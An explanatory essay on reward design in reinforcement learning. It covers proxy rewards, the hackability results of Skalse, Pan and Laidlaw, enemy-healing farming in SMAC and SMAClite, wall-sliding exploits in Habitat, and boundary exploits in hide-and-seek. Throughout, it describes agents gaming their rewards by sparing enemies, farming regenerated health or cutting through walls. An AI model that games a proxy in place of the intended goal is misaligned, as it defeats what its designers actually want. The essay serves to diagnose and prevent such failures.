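The discs stop receiving this reward if the ally dies or the fight ends, so they learn to keep a wounded ally out of danger and to leave the last enemy alive. A designer watching a replay may well take this for care. The ally can't recover on the open square, but a developer might later add a heal that takes an ally from 90 health to 100. Using it with 100 steps left would reduce the disc's total reward by 2, so the stand-in would teach the discs not to heal.

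A potential-based version of the bonus would reward a disc for approaching a wounded ally and penalize it for leaving. This would stop the discs from farming the bonus, just as it would stop the boat in the lagoon, but the discs still wouldn't heal anyone.

Designers also turn to stand-ins when the simulator supports the behaviour but agents never reach it. Dharna and colleagues describe this in NetHack, a dungeon game whose final goal, Ascension, requires carrying an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. The game can easily detect Ascension, but it is so rare that a reward for it alone is constant in practice and gives no usable signal. Developers commonly train on the game's score instead, which also counts killed monsters and collected gold. This stand-in failed in a 2021 competition, even though the game has all the mechanics Ascension needs. Many high-scoring agents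 stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

### The claw and the single camera

The robot claw that hovered between the camera and the object was trained with a stand-in reward based on human judgement. A person occasionally compared two video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward from these choices.

The hovering worked because a camera image does not record depth directly. A point at sideways position x, height y and depth z appears in the image at (x/z, y/z). A claw at (0.1, 0.2, 1) and an object at (0.2, 0.4, 2) therefore both appear at (0.1, 0.2), although the object is twice as far away. The person was judging whether the two overlapped in the picture. This was a plausible test because they do overlap during an ordinary grasp, but a claw can also overlap the object in the picture without touching it.

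The simulated scene had depth all along, and only the judges' picture lost it, so visual cues were enough to repair the reward.

### Penalties that stand for wear

Some stand-ins do their job. A walking robot's motors wear out and overheat, and most simulators track neither. They do compute the torque at each joint, so designers commonly subtract a penalty such as

λ Σ τ_j²

where τ_j is the torque at joint j and λ sets the weight. In an electric motor, the current grows roughly in proportion to the torque and the heat in the windings with the square of the current. The penalty therefore falls when the thing it stands for falls. Designers penalise energy use for similar reasons. They also penalise jerky motion, usually through the change from one action to the next.

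A designer can test whether a stand-in is genuine by asking whether an agent can maximise it without producing what it stands for, and whether the two stay correlated under heavy optimisation. A reward for standing near a wounded ally fails the first question, because a scripted disc that never leaves its ally's side could maximise it without helping. A robot can bring the torque penalty close to zero by lying on the floor instead of walking, but this does spare its motors, which is what the penalty stands for.

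The penalty's weight still has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per second for walking at 1 metre per second and uses 100 joules per second doing so. With a penalty of 0.005 per joule, walking gives a net reward of 0.5 per second. With a penalty of 0.02 per joule, the net is -1 per second, so the robot gets more reward by lying still.

Pan and colleagues tested the opposite mistake, a penalty that is too small. In a traffic simulator, under-penalising acceleration did no harm as they made the policy's network larger. In Riverraid, under-penalising jerky movement also did no harm with larger networks, but with longer training the true reward first rose along with the training reward and then fell. Smooth motion was part of the true goal in both cases, not a stand-in for wear, so these results are relevant only to choosing the penalty's weight. They suggest that a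 weight that works in a short run may be too small for a long one.

The formula can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues print an example of Eureka's output for a robot hand that turns an object, with a penalty for fast rotation. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5. Above that, it is

0.2 exp(−5 (speed − 0.5))

Because of the minus sign in the exponent, the penalty is largest just above 0.5 and shrinks as the object spins faster. It is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.001 at 1.5. Angular velocity is a suitable quantity to penalize, but under this formula a hand already over the limit can escape most of the penalty by spinning the object faster.

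### When a proxy is unhackable

Researchers call the reward that a designer actually uses a proxy, and the one that captures what the designer wants the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

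where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under each reward. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. So a designer can sometimes safely leave a term out of the reward, but leaving out one more can make it hackable.

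The main theorem is that if agents may choose their actions at random, any unhackable proxy that isn't constant must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is easiest to follow for agents that can pick a policy at random before an episode and follow it throughout. Such an agent can mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. Suppose that under the true reward, a third policy is worth as much as a mixture with 30 percent of the best policy, but under the proxy it is worth as much as a mixture with 70 percent. An even mixture is then better than the third policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must agree for every policy.

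Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for policies that depend only on the current state, even if we consider only near-optimal ones. They also state that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails if the policies' vectors of average visits to each state and action all lie on a single line.

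The torque penalty is almost certainly hackable by this standard too, so the definition can't distinguish genuine stand-ins from fake ones. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank differently.

The definition has the opposite weakness when a mechanic is missing. Suppose the true reward is health restored. On the open square it is always zero, so no policy scores worse than another, and the bonus for standing near the wounded counts as unhackable. To catch the fault, the designer has to include winning in the true reward or compare the policies in a simulator where healing works.

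### Proxies that fail only under pressure

Pan and colleagues sort bad proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an ontological error measures a different thing to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

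They built nine such proxies in four simulators and trained policies with networks of different sizes. Five of the proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those cases the fall came suddenly, once the network passed a certain size. The five were one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological proxies, and the only proxy with the wrong scope.

Those counts are too small to rank the kinds. The classification also doesn't show a designer which stand-ins are useful. For example, using closeness in place of healing is useless and using torque in place of wear is not, but both are classified as ontological substitutions.

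In the traffic example, the policy controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently, so the passengers on the ramp never got to work. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake.

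A designer could not have relied on the correlation between proxy and true reward to predict this kind of failure. Pan and colleagues measured that correlation across episodes and found it was clearly positive in most cases, including some in which the agent hacked the proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy may thus be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely or never meets, such as a car stopping on a ramp for ever, and a strong optimiser tends to end up in those situations.

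The definition also rules out any proxy for healing on the open square. Computing a correlation requires dividing by the standard deviation of the true reward. Health restored is constant on the open square, so its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. In a game with medics, standing near the wounded probably correlates with healing, because medics work there. If a designer carries a bonus for that behavior over to the open square, the bonus loses its justification, because the square has no healing mechanic.

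Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. As a remedy, they also tried penalizing visits to states and actions that are rare under the base policy. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The tomato world is a small grid in which a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
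|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone always did worse than the base policy, while those trained with the penalty always did better, though only slightly for the pandemic. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess which is best. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the base policy's behaviour, so training can't produce a behaviour that the base policy never shows.

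*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that the method depends heavily on which proxy the designer picks, and that its guarantee is weak for the worst proxy with the same correlation.

Whether a reward works as a stand-in depends on what it stands in for. In two studies using the insulin simulator, health and cost each failed as a stand-in for the other. Laidlaw and colleagues took the patient's health as the true reward and a reward that prioritized the cost of insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse. Their proxy was health risk, and their true reward was the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Their policies with larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose even after counting the savings from avoided emergency visits.

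*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as a proxy is optimized harder, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward could stop training near that point.

But with a stand-in that has no mechanic behind it, there may be no point at which task performance starts to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy and falling task performance as a working sign of over-optimisation, and warns that an exploit can also raise the proxy while quality stays the same. This happens with the disc that stands beside its wounded ally if the designer measures only healing, because its bonus rises throughout training while the amount of health restored stays at zero.

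## Half-built mechanics: healing and shields in StarCraft simulators

Once a designer adds a heal to the disc fight, a bonus can reward healing. But if enemies can recover too, a reward for damage can count the same health more than once. Agents have exploited this in two StarCraft II simulators, and a third leaves out recovery.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which runs the full commercial game but uses only its battles. Each allied unit has its own agent, with a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6 in the game's units of distance. The game's scripts control the enemy.

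Units in SMAC can recover in several ways. Protoss units have shields that an attacker must deplete before damaging their health. These shields grow back if the unit takes no new damage. Some other units slowly regain health. The Medivac, a flying medical unit, has a heal action instead of an attack.

SMAC passes the five-question check for healing. It stores health, a Medivac can restore it, and a healed soldier keeps shooting. Healing one ally means not healing another in the meantime. Agents can observe the health of allies within sight. The only gap is the Medivac's energy, which appears only in the global state. The policies don't receive that state, so a Medivac's policy has to infer from memory how much energy is left.

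The default reward has no term for healing. The whole team receives a shared reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning, so a Medivac contributes to the reward only through what the units it heals go on to do.

### Letting enemy shields grow back

The damage term counted lost shield points as well as lost health, which led to the shield farming that Dharna and colleagues describe. Samvelyan, who told them about it, recalls that the policies spared Protoss enemies they could have killed. The developers later patched the exploit.

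Regrowing shields reward stalling, as the payment for "staying healed" did in the disc fight. If a team could end the fight now for R points, waiting one step to shoot off another c points that have just grown back pays if

c > (1 − γ)R

Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 in all their experiments. With R = 300, waiting therefore increases the return if the enemy regains more than 3 points per step, averaged over the cycle of waiting and shooting. A larger bonus for winning raises this threshold, but it also makes the damage reward less important, which defeats the purpose of having one.

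### Keeping the enemy's healer alive

*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) describes a Python version of SMAC that doesn't need StarCraft II. Its developers couldn't see the game's code, so they rebuilt the rules from public information, their knowledge of the game, and trial and error.

On each step, SMAClite rewards the team for the health and shield points that enemies lose to attacks, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. It then divides the reward by the enemy team's full health and shields plus all possible bonuses, and multiplies by 20. A team that destroys every enemy should therefore score 20, though Michalski and colleagues note that regeneration can push the total higher.

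In the MMM2 scenario, ten allied units face twelve enemies. Each side has one Medivac, and the rest are Marines and the heavier Marauders. Agents trained with MAPPO, a common algorithm for teams, scored 24.63 on average. They left the enemy Medivac alive and sometimes stopped shooting at wounded soldiers so that it could heal them. They killed the Medivac last because it can't heal itself, so they couldn't restore its health and damage it again.

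We can estimate how much healing the agents farmed for reward. In StarCraft II, a Marine normally has 45 health, a Marauder 125 and a Medivac 150, so the enemy's eight Marines, three Marauders and one Medivac have 885 in total. Adding 120 points for kills and 200 for winning gives a supposed maximum of 1,205 points, which SMAClite scales to 20. If SMAClite uses the same health values, the extra 4.63 corresponds to about 280 points of damage, so the agents would have removed nearly a third more health than the enemy had at the start. The true figure is higher if the agents lost some of the fights, because those fights lowered the average.

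The agents could farm and still win. In a blog post titled "SMAClite", Michalski (2023) describes a video of the agents finishing a fight with two Marines and their own Medivac alive. He says the developers kept the behaviour because they found it "an interesting interaction". This is reasonable for a research toy, but it makes the score a poor measure of skill, because a team that wins promptly for 20 points ranks below one that farms for 24. Samvelyan and colleagues evaluate agents mainly by the share of fights they win, which farming can't inflate.

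The lack of a penalty for losses also seems to have affected the agents' behavior. In another scenario, three ranged Stalkers learned to keep running from five Zealots, which can only attack at close range, and to shoot them from a distance. When few Zealots remained, the Stalkers tended to stand still and shoot. Michalski and colleagues suggest that they did this because dying was not penalized.

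Attacks in SMAClite are also instant, whereas in StarCraft II they have an animation that sometimes gives the target time to step away. When two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a stationary structure with a slow attack, many algorithms reach the full score of 20 in SMAC, but the best algorithm averaged only about 15 in SMAClite. Michalski and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing animation, though they did not test this by adding one.

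They also moved their trained agents into SMAC without further training. The MMM2 team's score fell from 24.63 to 6.70. Scores also fell from 20 to 8.96 in a battle with no healers and from 20.25 to 4.48 in a fight at a narrow passage, so farming may not explain the MMM2 drop. The two simulators differ in how units move, attack and recover, so these results don't isolate the effect of healing.

### How SMAC counts enemy healing

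Michalski writes that agents don't farm the Medivac in the original SMAC because they receive negative reward when enemies heal. According to the SMAClite paper, SMAC subtracts each enemy's new health from its old health, so an enemy that heals from 50 to 100 contributes −50. Michalski and colleagues think this was unintended. They suggest that it may confuse agents and may explain why the best algorithms barely reach 17.5 on MMM2 in SMAC.

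*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives SMAC's reward as a plain sum of the reductions in enemy health, plus the bonuses for kills and winning. This agrees with Michalski if a reduction can be negative. But SMAC's own reward code contains a further operation. With the positive-only setting, it takes the absolute value of the step's total:

reward = |enemy health lost − enemy health regained + kill bonuses|

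Health here includes shields. SMAC adds the bonus for winning separately.

SMAC's default reward is positive-only. An optional setting, used in the experiments of *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on how teams of agents explore, also subtracts reward when allies suffer damage or die. Unless the designer changes it, the penalty is half the rate at which the same losses are rewarded for enemies. Michalski's description would fit this setting, since the reward can be negative. Under the default, when the enemy regains more than it loses, the negative total is turned into a positive reward.

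The table compares the rules. Its last column is for an enemy that starts with 100 health. The agents shoot it down to 50 and let it heal back to 100 four times, then kill it. The damage totals 300 and the healing 200. I leave out the bonuses.

| Rule | 30 damage and 10 healing in one step | 10 healing and no damage | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count damage only (SMAClite) | 30 | 0 | 300 |
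| Subtract healing | 20 | −10 | 100 |
| Take the absolute change | 20 | 10 | 500 |

The total of 500 assumes the agents hold their fire whenever the enemy heals. If they shoot at the same time, the two amounts partly cancel.

Under the absolute rule, enemy healing lowers the reward only when the agents do more damage than the enemy recovers in the same step. When they stop shooting, they earn reward for the healing itself. This contradicts Michalski's explanation, and it would make SMAC easier to farm than SMAClite. The title of a proposed change to SMAC's code, "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal", describes exactly what the formula allows. Ecosyste.ms' *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on the project, lists the change as open, along with an issue called "Bug in Reward function".

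The absolute rule also makes the low scores on MMM2 harder to explain. Subtraction may still be part of the reason, since the two rules give the same result when the fighting is heaviest. But Samvelyan and colleagues classed the scenario among their hardest, so agents may have lost more often. Training one algorithm on MMM2 under each rule would show how much the choice of rule affects the scores.

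A designer who borrows a simulator should therefore test its reward with a short script, such as one that wounds an enemy, holds fire while the enemy heals, and prints the reward at each step. The script should run on the version used for training, because SMAC's rules come partly from StarCraft II, which its publisher updates. According to the readme of WhiRL's *SMAC*, performance is not always comparable between versions of the game.

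### Why subtraction isn't quite enough

Without discounting, subtraction removes all the profit from healing. Let h_t be an enemy's health at step t. If the fight lasts T steps, the rewards add up to

(h_0 − h_1) + (h_1 − h_2) + … + (h_{T−1} − h_T) = h_0 − h_T

The intermediate values cancel, so an enemy that starts with 100 health and dies pays 100 however often it heals.

Discounting spoils the cancellation, because the agents receive the reward for damage before they pay for the healing. Suppose they do 50 damage now and the enemy regains it 20 steps later. With a discount of 0.99, the result is

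50 − 50 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.1

The agents are left with a profit of about 9 points although the enemy is as healthy as before.

This profit is relative to leaving the enemy alone, and killing it at once would still pay more. For an enemy that eventually dies, we can rearrange the discounted total as

h_0 − (1 − γ)(h_1 + γh_2 + γ²h_3 + …)

Each step therefore reduces the agents' return by 1 percent of the enemy's remaining health, discounted. The 9 points come from holding the enemy at 50 instead of 100 for 20 steps, but a dead enemy incurs no penalty. With regained health subtracted, it is therefore never worthwhile to spare an enemy merely to wound it again. Repeating the cycle forever can't earn more than the 50 points from the first hit. If the reward counted only damage, repeating the cycle every 21 steps forever would be worth about 263 points.

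The remaining fault is that the reward gives credit for early damage whether or not it helps the team win. On the scale of MMM2, a team that does 700 damage in the opening moments, kills nobody and loses would earn close to 700 points. A patient team that wins and collects all 1,205 points around step 80 would get a discounted total of only about 539, so the losing team would score higher even without any healing.

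### Removing the profit with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, which would have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, also repairs the reward for damage. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policy is best. The extra reward has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score of the state. For damage, a natural choice is minus the enemy's health. The reward for a step is then

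h_t − γh_{t+1}

The only difference from subtraction is the γ in front of the new health. Because of it, the sum cancels even with discounting:

(h_0 − γh_1) + γ(h_1 − γh_2) + γ²(h_2 − γh_3) + … = h_0 − γᵀh_T

If the enemy dies, h_T is zero and the agents get h_0, here 100 points, whatever happened in between.

We can check this on the cycle that gained the agents 9 points. Doing 50 damage to an enemy at full health now gives a reward of 100 − 0.99 × 50, or 50.5. The agents then get 0.5 per step while the enemy stays at 50 health, and lose 49 when it heals. The discounted total over the 21 steps is about 19 points. Agents who never fire get the same total, at 1 point per step from an enemy at full health, so the cycle no longer gives an advantage.

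If a fight ends with enemies alive, for example because all the allies died, the designer must set the score to zero at the end, as if no enemy health remained. Otherwise a losing team would earn more reward the more damage it had done, and the guarantee would no longer hold. With this correction, the shaping adds h_0 to every policy's total, so the best policy depends on the rest of the reward. In the MMM2 example, both teams get 885 points from shaping, and the patient team comes out ahead because only it gets the bonuses.

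If the total reward from a fight is the same for every policy, an algorithm that uses only that total learns nothing from it. Many algorithms, however, estimate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. For these algorithms, an immediate reward of 50.5 for a hit is useful feedback long before anyone wins. In the long run, the shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

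The designer can also reward only kills, not damage. An enemy dies only once, so healing creates no extra reward, but agents get no credit for damage until an enemy dies. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) includes this variant in its experiments on SMAX, the simulator without healing. The reward for each kill is the win bonus divided by the number of enemies. SMAC's sparse option goes further and gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This also prevents healing from creating extra reward, but in experiments without a damage reward, SMAC's agents learned to leave the field of control.

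### Rewarding the team's own healer

The same reasoning applies to a bonus for healing allies. Suppose a designer adds 1 point to SMAC's default reward for every point of health that a Medivac restores. An ally that loses 50 health and gets it back then earns the team 50 points, because the default reward subtracts nothing for the lost health. The team earns the most by letting enemies keep wounding its soldiers, as long as none of them dies, and its Medivacs would look excellent if judged by health restored.

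If the designer instead scores states by the allied team's total health, a, the shaping reward is γa_{t+1} − a_t. Healing raises this reward and damage lowers it, so a soldier gains nothing from being shot and then healed. The designer again sets the score to zero at the end of the fight.

Potential-based shaping can help agents discover healing when it helps the team win, but it can't make them heal more than the rest of the reward justifies. A designer who wants healing even where it doesn't help the team win, such as for a soldier who will play no further part in the battle, needs to change the best policy, which potential-based shaping can't do. The designer could instead count the health of surviving allies in the final score. The team gets that reward only once, so it can't earn more by repeatedly wounding and healing the same soldier.

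### What SMAX gains and loses by leaving healing out

*JaxMARL* gives several reasons for replacing SMAC with SMAX: SMAC's engine is slow and needs a lot of memory, SMAC limits the variety of scenarios, and training two learning teams against each other takes considerable engineering. SMAX was also meant to provide a less exploitable enemy. Michalski and colleagues had found that SMAC's enemy units march towards a fixed point and attack whatever they meet. Changing the difficulty of the game's AI, or removing it, made no difference to the units' behaviour.

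SMAC's battles are also too predictable. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that recent algorithms win nearly every fight in most scenarios, and that a policy that sees only the current step number can win in many of them. A Medivac could then learn to heal a particular Marine at step 12 because that Marine is always wounded by then, without responding to its health. SMACv2 therefore generates a new scenario for each fight, so that agents have to use what they observe. SMAX includes both these scenarios and the original ones.

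SMAX runs on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of battles at once. In a small battle, a single copy of SMAX runs more than six times as fast as SMAC, and 100 copies run at a combined 45,000 steps per second. In a battle of 57 units, SMAC runs at 27 steps per second, while 10,000 copies of SMAX run at a combined 190,000. One training run with PPO, a standard algorithm, was 31 times faster in SMAX than in SMAC. When many runs shared one graphics card, the speed-up reached 40,000-fold.

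Most of this speed probably comes from running so many fights in parallel rather than from leaving out healers. A heal only adds to a number that the simulator already stores. SMAClite computes healing, and its faster version takes 41 percent less time per step than SMAC on MMM2, without a graphics processor.

SMAX's default reward gives agents credit at each step for the share of enemy health they remove, plus a bonus or penalty at the end of the fight. If the damage rewards for a complete victory add up to 1 and the win bonus is also 1, a winning team gets half its total from damage. On MMM2 in SMAClite, damage accounts for 73 percent of the supposed maximum and the win bonus for 17 percent, before agents increase the damage share by farming.

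No unit in SMAX regains health, so a team can't be rewarded for more damage than the health its enemies started with. The reward is the same whether it counts only damage, subtracts healing from damage, or uses the absolute change in health. Using the absolute change is a mistake that matters in SMAC but would be harmless in SMAX, where it would go unnoticed until a developer added a medic. Agents in SMAX can't exploit healing for reward, and they can't learn to heal either, because a bonus for restored health would be zero in every fight.

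## Wrong walls, wrong physics and learned worlds

Suppose the designer of the disc fight adds walls so that the discs can take cover. A disc moves 1 unit per step, the walls are half a unit thick, and the code checks only whether the disc's new position lies inside a wall. A disc close to a wall can then cross it in one step. It now makes sense to give a disc a bonus for putting a wall between itself and an enemy, because walls stop shots and block sight, but the disc can earn the bonus by passing through the wall.

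The usual warning signs are missing because the bonus varies, the discs learn, and they do end up behind walls. The designer finds the fault only by watching how the discs get behind the walls or by moving the policy to a setting with proper walls.

### Robots that slid along walls

In the 2019 AI Habitat Challenge, teams built agents to navigate scanned buildings in a simulator called Habitat. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether the agents that do best in such a simulator also do best on a real robot.

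In their version of the task, an agent starts in an unfamiliar place and receives camera images, its own position and the position of a goal. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 200 steps. A second measure, SPL, also takes the length of the route into account. For one attempt it equals

success × shortest length / max(length travelled, shortest length)

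An agent that travels 10 metres where 8 would have been enough scores 0.8, and one that never arrives scores 0.

The researchers trained nine models in Habitat, each for 500 million steps. They then set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera to make a copy for the simulator. Each model attempted five routes three times in each arrangement, both on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and in the scanned copy. The 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, and the 405 in simulation took less than a minute.

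Under the 2019 challenge settings, all but one of the models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues traced part of this gap to the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Habitat then measured the distance travelled as a straight line between its positions before and after the step, even if that line went through the wall. Agents learned to use this to cut corners, and recorded routes shorter than any real robot could take. LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches something.

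Designers of navigation agents want to reward reaching the goal by a short route, so rewriting that reward would not have helped.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* describes an exploit that came from the reward rather than from a simulator error. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated worker to walk into the path of a factory robot, in order to expose flaws in the robot's collision avoidance. The worker got a large reward for a collision and a small one for every step spent close to the moving robot. It learned to collect the small reward by stepping in front of the robot until the laser scanner stopped it, stepping away so that the robot started again, and repeating this until time ran out. A real worker could do the same. Huck and colleagues changed the reward to count only the riskiest moment of each episode, and found no more cases of this behavior.

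### Measuring whether a simulator predicts the real robot

To compare simulation with reality, Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary Pearson correlation across models. If model i scores x_i in simulation and y_i on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the coefficient is

Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points (x_i, y_i) lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if a model's simulated score is no guide to its real one. It ignores the level of the scores, so a simulator in which every model succeeds exactly twice as often as on the robot would still get a 1. The points would lie on a rising straight line, and the models would be in the right order.

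Under the challenge settings, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Kadian and colleagues then tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, sliding off with no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The challenge settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

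The table gives the average SPL of each model in the laboratory room and its copy. "Noise" is the random error in movements during training, as a multiple of the error estimated for the real robot. Each model's input was depth images, colour images, or depth estimated from colour.

| Model sees | Training settings | Real robot | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
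| Depth | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | No noise, sliding | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No noise, sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | Noise 0.5, no sliding | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
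| Colour | Noise 1, no sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | No noise, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Among the three models trained with sliding, the one with estimated depth beat the one with true depth by 0.80 to 0.70 when the test allowed sliding. The estimated-depth model lost by 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot, and it also lost in the simulator without sliding. Of the 36 pairs among the nine models, the simulator ranked nine wrongly on SPL with sliding and five without.

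The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. These averages do not support Kadian and colleagues' claim that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". In larger simulated buildings full of furniture, turning sliding off lowered the three models' average more, from 0.61 to 0.34, while the others fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The three may have relied on sliding mostly in tight spaces, and a room with a few cardboard boxes has fewer of those. The laboratory results do show that sliding spoiled the comparison between models.

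Nine models allow only a rough estimate of the correlation. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of −0.55 to 0.75 for the value of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the value of 0.844. The ranges overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the correlations differ, because both values use the same models and the same robot runs. The models are also closely related, with three kinds of input and three training settings among them. With 45 robot runs per model, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

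Another reason the correlation for success is low is that nearly every model scores close to 100 percent in simulation, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between them.

The high figures may be slightly inflated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models on which they report the result. A fresh set of models in a different room would be a fairer test. However, the team had found a physical reason to turn sliding off, so the improvement is much less likely to be a fluke. The choice of zero movement noise has weaker support, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was inaccurate, in which case the simulator predicted the robot's performance better with no noise than with the wrong noise.

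According to Kadian and colleagues, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, like Habitat, let robots slide along walls by default in 2020. They said sliding was also common in simulators built on physics engines, such as Gibson and AI2-THOR, because it makes movement smooth for a human player. Kadian and colleagues changed Habitat to turn sliding off. Defaults change between versions, so before using a navigation simulator it is worth driving a robot into a wall at an angle to see whether it keeps moving.

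### Hide-and-seek with working lines of sight

Line of sight depended only on distance in the open square, but not in the simulator OpenAI built for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

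Each agent had a 135-degree cone of vision in front of it, and it saw another agent only if that agent was inside the cone and nothing blocked the straight line between them. Because of the cone, a seeker could watch a hider that was facing away. This made an ambush possible, which it never is between two discs on the open square.

Apart from penalties for leaving the play area, the reward depended only on visibility. At each step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward, so a hider's visibility rewards for the episode totaled between −144 and 144.

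At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get over the shelter walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

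Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. Rewarding hiders for staying out of sight was enough to teach them to use boxes, because boxes in the simulator blocked sight and stayed where hiders locked them. The hiders also had to choose how to use their 96 steps of preparation, since a lone hider often didn't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

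The agents learned to build shelters only as part of hiding. When Baker and colleagues later trained them to build a shelter around a cylinder, the agents learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch and did no better in the end. They learned faster than those starting from scratch on some other tests, including one that involved placing boxes on marked spots.

### Endless space, leaking walls and flying boxes

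The agents also exploited several errors in this simulator. In early versions, the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders grabbed a wall during their head start and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and that they would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in 2019 that hiders ran off with a box only "in rare cases". In both accounts the hiders were out of sight, so the reward was correct and the error was the missing edge.

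The developers added walls around the play area and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it. Since a hider earns at most 1 per step for staying hidden, the penalty cancels the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

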